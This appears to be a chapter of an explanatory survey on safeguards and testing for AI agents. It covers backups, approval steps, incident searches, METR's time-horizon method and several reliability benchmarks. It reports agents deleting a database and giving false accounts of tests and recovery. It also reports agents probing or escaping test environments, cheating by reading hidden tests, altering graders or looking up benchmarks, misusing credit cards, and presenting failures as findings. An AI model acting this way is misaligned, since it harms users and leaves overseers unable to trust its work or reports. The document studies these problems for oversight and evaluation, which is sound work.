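Backups help after other safeguards have failed. If a company copies its database once a day and an agent deletes it at a random moment, the company loses an average of 12 hours of changes. Hourly copies reduce this to 30 minutes but take more storage and computing. Restoring a backup also discards legitimate changes made since it was taken, including those by people uninvolved in the mistake, and it cannot undo effects outside the system, such as a detective having read a false tip. The agent must not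 have permission to delete the backups, and staff should practise restoring them so that they do not have to rely on an agent to tell them whether it is possible.

The harness can wait for a person's approval before it runs an irreversible action. Lemkin's instruction to show all changes first was meant to work this way, but the agent could proceed without him. An enforced approval step would have held the command until he responded. However, the agent may then sit idle overnight, and frequent requests are as easy to approve without checking here as in a browser. Human approval of every submission is hardly practical for an automated test that visits many pages.

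*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic uses to look for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is sensible because it stops a persistent agent from trying another route, but a false alarm can discard hours of legitimate work.

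For the October cases, Anthropic built tools that blocked all the described actions in tests. The company already knew about those actions, so the result is weak evidence that the tools will catch new ones. Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models, but acknowledges that alignment training alone is not yet sufficient.

### Finding and reporting incidents

Logs are useful only if someone searches them. Anthropic found three of its four cybersecurity incidents by having agents search about 141,000 transcripts, its term for trajectories. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company noticed these runs in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident among them. It dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

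Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as severe as the four. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign that the agent could have reached an outside system. The review also relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by its own family of models.

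The harness should write the logs, and the agent should not be able to alter them. Replit's agent gave false information about its test results and about whether recovery was possible, so a record it wrote itself would have been of little use. Full logs also create risks because they may contain passwords and customers' private data.

Public reports let other developers learn from an incident. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone, groups press coverage of the same event under one entry. Its *Replit* page summarises the deletion and qualifies the main claims with "reportedly". Such a collection cannot show how often agents cause damage, because companies and users have reasons not to disclose incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered three real companies' websites during a test in May 2026 only after The Wall Street Journal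 approached it. Google says that the model stopped each time.

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, called Anthropic's voluntary disclosure encouraging but said that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". The search for the fourth cybersecurity incident supports his point, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts only when it prepared to show its records to someone else. However, outside reviewers need access to sensitive logs, and publishing every detail could help attackers exploit systems that their owners have not yet repaired. A company can notify the affected organisation before finishing its own analysis and publish the technical details later. In Philadelphia, earlier notification would have shortened the wait by up to nine or ten days, but it would not have reduced the 72 days that passed before anyone at Anthropic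 knew there was something to report.

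## Long tasks and cheating on agent tests

Anthropic found the false murder tip by reviewing records of its models' actions. People who test agents have to read such records too, because an agent can pass a test by cheating. Cheating affects even the best-known measure of agents' progress, METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability.

### From human times to a time horizon

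A task's length here is the time a skilled person needs to finish it. Agents are usually several times faster. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, its length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. A fourth person who gave up would not change the result. If there are no successful attempts, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.

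The agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of task length. It falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones. The chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits h and β to each model's results. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

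In this invented example, agents A and B both have a 50% horizon of eight hours, but β is 1 for A and 0.5 for B.

| Task length | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| 30 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 33% |

Two agents with the same 50% horizon can have different 80% horizons, such as two hours for agent A and 30 minutes for agent B. Someone who needs a two-hour job done would prefer A, but a chart of 50% horizons would show no difference between them.

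A horizon averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also does not add up the lengths of independent tasks. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because nobody needs the answer to one problem to start the next.

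### Where the 228 tasks ran out

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the task set to 228 tasks, from 170 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. No task was longer than 30 hours.

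METR needs tasks on both sides of the crossing to find where a curve crosses 50%. By early 2026 the best models failed so few of the tasks that little data constrained the long end of the curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve past the data. In May METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

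METR has so few long tasks that a handful of them could move an estimate by hours. When it left out the 34 public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Opus 4.6 may simply be good at problems of this kind, which are common among METR's longest tasks.

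Results on very short tasks also affect the fitted curve. For an agent with an eight-hour horizon, the formula puts the chance of failing a one-minute task at about 1 in 480 if β is 1, and about 1 in 230,000 if β is 2, which gives a steeper curve. Models do occasionally fail such tasks, and a single failure is so improbable under the steeper curve that the fitting procedure produces a flatter one, even if the steeper curve matches the long tasks better. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

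METR tried several other changes to the analysis. The table gives the effects on recent models as of March 2026.

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, similar for most models | Lower for most recent models |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower | Little change |
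| Correction for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower | Perhaps 20% higher |

The last row is the least certain, and METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60% in the 50% horizon. It calculated that 80% of its researchers' estimates of how long tasks take humans are within a factor of four of the true time. Tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to appear among the longest, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled, and the best models' horizons are probably too high.

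### How fast horizons grow

The rate of growth is less sensitive to errors in the human times. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double too, and the growth rate would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertain times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. That would make the times for those tasks too short compared with the others, and might change the growth rate.

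The choice of tasks has a larger effect. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. Some of that difference arises because METR re-estimated only some of the models. But changes in individual estimates also steepened the trend. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

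A doubling may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using the same number of tasks and 26 AIs, he found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In METR's January estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of less than four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so part of the rapid growth between those two models may be due to the small rise in difficulty over this range.

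### Counting the runs in which an agent cheated

The calculation so far assumes that an agent that passes a task has done the work. But an agent can also pass by looking up the answer, reading tests that should have stayed hidden, changing the program that grades it, or writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored results. METR calls this *reward hacking*. Some of the tasks METR removed or rewrote in January had been too easy to pass this way.

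METR checks for cheating before it publishes a time horizon. An evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people look for more by hand, and several reviewers decide how to score the cheating found. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate depended on how it counted the cheating it detected.

An invented case shows how much can turn on this decision. An agent attempts ten tasks, each 16 hours long. It solves three as intended, fails four and cheats on three. If β is 1, the formula gives these horizons:

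| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 3 of 10 | 6.9 hours |
| Leave them out | 3 of 7 | 12 hours |
| Count them as successes | 6 of 10 | 24 hours |

None of the three ways to count a cheating run is clearly right. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the agent could not have solved the task honestly, but it may have taken the shortcut only because it was quicker. Leaving the run out makes the horizon too high if the agent cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it, because the remaining tasks are then easier than the full set. Running the tasks again with the loophole closed would give a better answer, but this is expensive for tasks of this length and works only for loopholes that someone has noticed.

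The first row is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to use the agent, because a customer who asks for a faster program and gets one that recognises the benchmark has received nothing useful. The lowest estimate may falsely reassure someone worried about what the agent could do if it tried. All three rows leave out undetected cheating, which the grader has counted as success.

### The logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

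Comparisons between models also depend on the harness. When METR moved its evaluations to new software, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse than they had under the old system. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project published at ICLR 2026, tried to make such comparisons fairer by running models through common harnesses. It covered nine models and nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

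Many models let the user choose how much they reason before they answer. More reasoning costs more, but in most of the leaderboard's comparisons, the higher setting lowered accuracy. The models date from 2025, so this may not hold for newer ones, but it is a reason to test the more expensive setting before adopting it.

The researchers also used a language model to search the logs for behaviour that the leaderboard scores did not reveal. Instead of solving the task, some agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, which could inflate their scores. Others had misused credit cards when booking flights in a simulated customer service test. The researchers published the logs so that others could look for problems they had missed.

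### METR's new tasks in November

On 20 November 2026 METR replaced its outdated estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer than those in the previous set.

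The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes this figure to the news site The Information, which named GPT-6 Astra as one of these models, and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days). In January METR estimated 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so growth was still fast in November, with no sign of further acceleration. A week is far beyond the range for which METR had many measured human times in January, and the longest of the new tasks also rely on estimated times.

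Models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. METR's employees design evaluations themselves, so they were well placed to judge, although another laboratory could not apply their standard of usefulness automatically. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

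Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the more creative tasks and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them. He added that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI, the research group that built MirrorCode, has gone further by testing models on jobs its staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports results for six models in five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch graded their output against requirements it would also apply to a person, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over to a model.

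Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't show that they could do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues also say that Epoch would have rejected every one of these results, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it.

One error would have been hard to catch for someone who didn't know the subject. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. METR's staff check for this fault in their own evaluations before they trust the results. A program could have checked the arithmetic, but the conclusion was wrong because the agent had misunderstood where the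 numbers came from.

Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's chart style but still produced a graph with far too much information, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others on real Epoch tasks in November, and none of them met the standard for employees either. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so the usual benchmarks would not have predicted this result.

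Epoch already uses AI for part of its basic chart-making, though, and it removed that task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps the test difficult, but it also makes the scores understate how much of Epoch's work models can do. Epoch is also a single small organisation, and its tasks lean towards research and communication.

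### From checkable tasks to other work

A long horizon is good evidence that an agent can carry out many steps that depend on one another, and can recover from errors when its environment exposes them. Work with no clear way to check the result also requires these abilities, so an agent with a short horizon would probably fail at it. But such work also requires deciding what is worth doing and when the result is good enough. METR's original tasks hardly test this, because their instructions specify both. Understanding AI, a newsletter, observes that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing.

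METR measures task length by timing people who know little about the project beforehand, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on the same system for years might finish a "40-hour" task in much less time. METR also found in earlier work that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it, and its later study of software maintainers confirmed this.

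Developers can reward a model automatically for correct code or a correct proof and repeat this millions of times, but they have no comparable signal for choosing a good research direction. Horizon tasks with automatic scoring resemble the tasks that training improves most, so training may widen the gap between models' horizons and their ability to do other work.

The opposing argument is that agents will make the same progress on other work, only later. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at very different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If judgment-heavy work follows the same trend from a lower starting point, agents' long horizons on checkable tasks are an early sign of what they will be able to do elsewhere.

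Figures from inside AI companies allow a rough test of this argument. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both the extrapolated and internal horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put the internal ones about five doublings, or 18 months, behind. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted, which would mean the delay is getting longer.

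The size of the gap is uncertain because the extrapolation starts from scores on a general index of capabilities instead of METR's own measurements of the same models. The choice of curve alone can also change an 80% horizon by a factor of two. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a factor of 33. It is harder to tell from four months of data at one company whether the gap will keep growing.

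## Whether agents succeed every time

An agent that completes the same tasks every time is easier to use than one with the same success rate whose successes vary from run to run, because users can learn which tasks to give it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline requests from the customer service test τ-bench. The paper excluded the other 24 airline requests because an earlier study had found errors in them.

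They took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided it into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, actions and costs across five runs |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Success with reworded instructions, new data formats or simulated faults, relative to normal success |
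| Predictability | Does its confidence show whether it succeeded? | The agent's own estimate after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | GPT-4o's reading of the trajectory |

### Consistent outcomes

For each task, let p be the share of runs that succeed. The task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², and an agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes in five runs give a consistency of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from ability. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs on every task therefore scores 0.36, while one that always solves the same 80% of tasks scores 1.

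With only five runs per task, an erratic agent can look more consistent than it is. An agent with an even chance of success on every task has a true consistency score of zero, but it will score about 0.2 on average because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, even though Rabanser and colleagues had set the temperature to zero where possible. At that setting, a model picks its most probable next word instead of choosing partly at random, but some variation remains, for example from rounding in calculations that run in parallel. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs also varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

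### Calibration and discrimination

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. An agent is *calibrated* if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* measures whether it reports higher confidence for its successes than for its failures. Suppose two agents each solve seven of ten tasks:

| | Confidence in the 7 successes | Confidence in the 3 failures | Calibration | Discrimination |
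| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 70% | 70% | Perfect | None |
| Agent B | 40% | 20% | Poor | Perfect |

Agent A's user knows that about three results in ten are wrong, but not which ones. Agent B's confidence estimates are too low, but a user who accepts every result with an estimate above 30% will get all seven successes and no failures.

Rabanser and colleagues base their overall predictability score on the Brier score, which combines both properties. Their score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Agent A scores 0.79 and agent B about 0.74, although B's estimates are more useful for deciding which results to check. The two properties are therefore worth reporting separately, as they also do.

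Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its actual success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, but most models were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, accepting only the results a model was most confident in hardly raised the success rate for most models.

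### Faults, rewording and broken rules

Most models still performed well when data formats changed or when simulated faults such as timeouts occurred. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt performance more, particularly on GAIA. A GAIA agent that interprets a question slightly differently may begin a different web search and never return to the right one, whereas an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from.

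In the fault test, the testing software injected a fault into 20% of calls, but the published procedure retries each of these calls up to three times, with a rising chance of recovery. Only about 2% of all calls would still have failed after the retries, so the high scores are weak evidence that agents can handle a service that is really down.

The newest models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. To get a safety score, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations and subtract the result from 1. An agent that does the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks and an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% both score 0.99. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but the safety score can partly hide them too.

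Overall reliability rose only slightly over two years of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do, that they used only one harness for each, and that other researchers might choose other measures. The results also predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers argue that their tests could have exposed the weaknesses behind the Replit deletion and Operator's egg purchase in advance, which is plausible, but they did not test either product.

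### Changing the agent's configuration

Wiedmann and colleagues studied how much results change when a user sets up the same agent differently. They gave the agent four scientific tasks: estimating from images how much the light of galaxies has been stretched on its way to Earth, finding the sections of DNA that switch genes on, predicting how RNA molecules fold, and answering astronomy questions. The agent could use specialist models, including one for each task, but had to write its own code to run them.

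| Setting | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Information | None; which specialist model to use; how to run it; a full recipe for the task |
| Written reasoning | None; discarded after each step; kept |
| Verification | Four, from no request to an order not to submit without convincing evidence |
| Time limit | 5, 10 or 20 minutes |
| Model | Small, medium or large Qwen3.5 |

These levels give 432 configurations for each task. The researchers ran each configuration five times, for a total of 8,640 runs across the tasks. Further experiments with other models and an extra tool brought the total to 18,240.

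In 42% of configurations, the agent submitted an answer in time in some runs but not in others. The share ranged from 18% for the astronomy questions to 72% for RNA folding. Wiedmann and colleagues also analyzed how scores varied on the three tasks other than astronomy, excluding runs that did hardly better than a trivial answer. Differences between configurations explained 46% of the variation, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 54%.

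Averaging several runs reduces this noise. With n runs, the share of variation that reflects real differences between configurations is 0.46n / (1 + 0.46(n − 1)). With one run the share is 46%, so more than half of the variation is noise. With five runs it is 81%. Researchers often accept 80% as reliable enough, which takes about five runs on average and between four and seven for individual tasks.

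### Explaining the task and checking the answer

Information had the largest effect on all three of those tasks. For each setting, Wiedmann and colleagues divided the range of average scores across its levels by the typical variation between repeated runs. This ratio was 1.5 to 1.9 for information, 0.2 to 1.3 for model size and 0.1 to 0.3 for the time limit. Better-informed agents also finished sooner, cost less and predicted their own scores more accurately.

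The ranking depends on which levels the researchers chose. A full recipe leaves the agent little to work out, so it unsurprisingly helps more than ten extra minutes. The main experiments also used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the researchers repeated them with Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, the time limit had the largest effect. Someone whose agent keeps failing should probably try explaining the task better before paying for a larger model, but the experiments do not show that this works best for every model.

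With more time, the small and medium models finished more often but scored lower on average, while the large model improved on both measures. The researchers suggest that a weaker agent may use the extra time to continue with a bad approach until it has something to submit.

Asking the agent to verify its work had little effect. Even the strictest instructions raised the share of runs in which the agent compared its answer with reference data only from 19% to 22%. In about three quarters of runs, it checked only the format. Wiedmann and colleagues then added a tool that scored the agent's current answer against the correct solution. Checks against reference data roughly tripled regardless of the prompt, and both models tested scored higher on every task.

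This is good evidence that agents will use a check if they have one. It is weaker evidence about tools in general, because this tool showed agents how close they were to the right answer. No instruction could do that, and nobody could provide such a tool for a new scientific problem. A realistic tool would use something weaker, such as a set of examples with known answers. However, the researchers found that agents used the tool to search for the answer by trial and error in only 4.4% of runs, and that excluding those runs barely changed the results.

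The astronomy questions show why consistency alone is not enough. The agents' underlying model could answer about 97% of them without help, and the specialist model only 67%. But the agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs, and their average score was 68.5%. Repeating the runs would not have revealed this mistake, because the agents made it nearly every time.

### Everyday tasks in ShellBench

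The models in both studies are older or weaker than the best of late 2026. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. The tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical request has 43 words and comes with 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. Ten tasks have automatic checks. For the other 90, GPT-6.1 Sol grades the result against a list of criteria, and the agent fails if the result misses any of them.

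*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reported the first results, which covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. By December, the study had grown to 19 models in five harnesses, with three levels of reasoning effort and three attempts at each level. One model did not run in one of the harnesses, so the total is 84,600 attempts. The table shows averages for eight of the models.

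| Model | Passed a single attempt | Passed all three attempts | Failed a safety criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 14.3% |
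| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% |

GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts 75.1% of the time. If its attempts were independent and had the same chance of passing on every task, it would have passed at least one about 95% of the time and all three only 24%. Its successes are therefore concentrated on certain tasks. It passed all three attempts about half the time, failed all three a quarter of the time, and had mixed results in the remaining quarter.

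Koc points out that some of the mixed results may come from the grader, because it graded each attempt only once. People who checked 278 of its decisions on individual criteria agreed with 90% of them.

The strict grading also affects what counts as inconsistent. In one task, the agent had to recommend a restaurant for dinner and list the exact files behind its decision on budget and timing. It chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220. In 518 attempts, its only fault was leaving out a required source. An agent that sometimes left out a file would look unreliable on this task even if it recommended the right restaurant every time.

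### Safety failures and settings in ShellBench

Across all models, 17.1% of attempts failed at least one safety criterion, as did 11.2% of the attempts that met every criterion for correct work. Some safety criteria cover obvious harm, such as recommending that the user pay the same bill twice, but others are broader. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed because the agent's plan did not properly allow for collecting a child from school. An agent could fail this way just by not mentioning the pickup. The grader may also be too severe on safety, since people who checked its judgments agreed with 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures.

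The choice of harness mattered less than the choice of model overall, but not among the best models. The best and worst harnesses were 8.3 percentage points apart for a typical model, while the best and worst models were 48 points apart in a typical harness. Among the five leading models, the gap between harnesses was 9.6 points and the gap between models was 7.9. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, passed 64.7% of attempts in the harness Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, another of the five harnesses, but it ranked only third on average.

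More reasoning helped 18 of the 19 models. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 66.4% at its highest. It beat every other model at its highest setting, although it ranked fourth by the averages in the table.

### Whether reliability is only capability

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that these measures only capture ability, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. They accept that this is true of a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect.

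By their formula, an agent with an average success rate of a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At a success rate of 95%, consistency must be between 0.81 and 1, so measuring it separately adds little. At 60%, roughly the level of the best models on ShellBench, it can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.

In practice, however, ShellBench models with similar success rates also have similar repeatability. The five models that passed the most single attempts are also the five that most often passed all three. GPT-6.2 Astra passed all three slightly more often than GPT-6.1 Sol despite a lower success rate, but such exceptions are small. These results support the objection for repeated success. They do not contradict the finding that small models can be more consistent, because an agent that fails every attempt scores well on outcome consistency but not on passing all three.

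The objection is much weaker for the other dimensions. On GAIA, newer models solved more tasks without getting better at telling their successes from their failures. More capable models are not always safer either. Gemini 4 Carbon passed far more ShellBench attempts than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but among attempts that were otherwise correct, it failed a safety criterion in 13.8%, compared with 6.8% for Kimi. A buyer could not see this gap from success rates alone, though part of it may arise because the two models succeeded on different sets of tasks.

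### When variation does no harm

Across all models and harnesses on ShellBench, agents passed 42.9% of single attempts. They passed at least one of three attempts 59.9% of the time, and all three 26.5%. A user who can tell which results are good can get close to 59.9%, but 26.5% is the better guide for someone who acts on every result.

When results can be checked reliably, an inconsistent agent can be better than a consistent one. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, and another has a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt. After three attempts at each task, the first will still have solved 60%, and the second about 94%. Searches that use a proof checker succeed in the same way, despite thousands of failed attempts. Several cheap attempts may also cost less than one expensive one. Koc and colleagues estimate that an attempt costs $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.10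 with GPT-6 Astra, so three attempts with Sol would cost about half as much as one with Astra, not counting the time spent checking the results.

The check has to catch the errors the agent actually makes. In the dinner task, a saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but according to an email it is closed that evening for a private party. Another restaurant has a free table, but at a more distant branch. Either recommendation would look sensible at a glance, and the user would have to search through 180 files to find the problem.

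Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because someone reviews its work before it takes effect. The same agent may be unacceptable if it issues refunds without review. For some work, such as suggesting ideas, users want the results to vary.

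Differences in how the agent does a task can matter even when every run succeeds. An auditor has more to examine if the agent takes its steps in a different order each time, and a company cannot easily budget for a job whose cost changes from run to run. If each attempt would send a message or place an order, the harness can let the agent prepare several drafts and submit only the one a person chooses.
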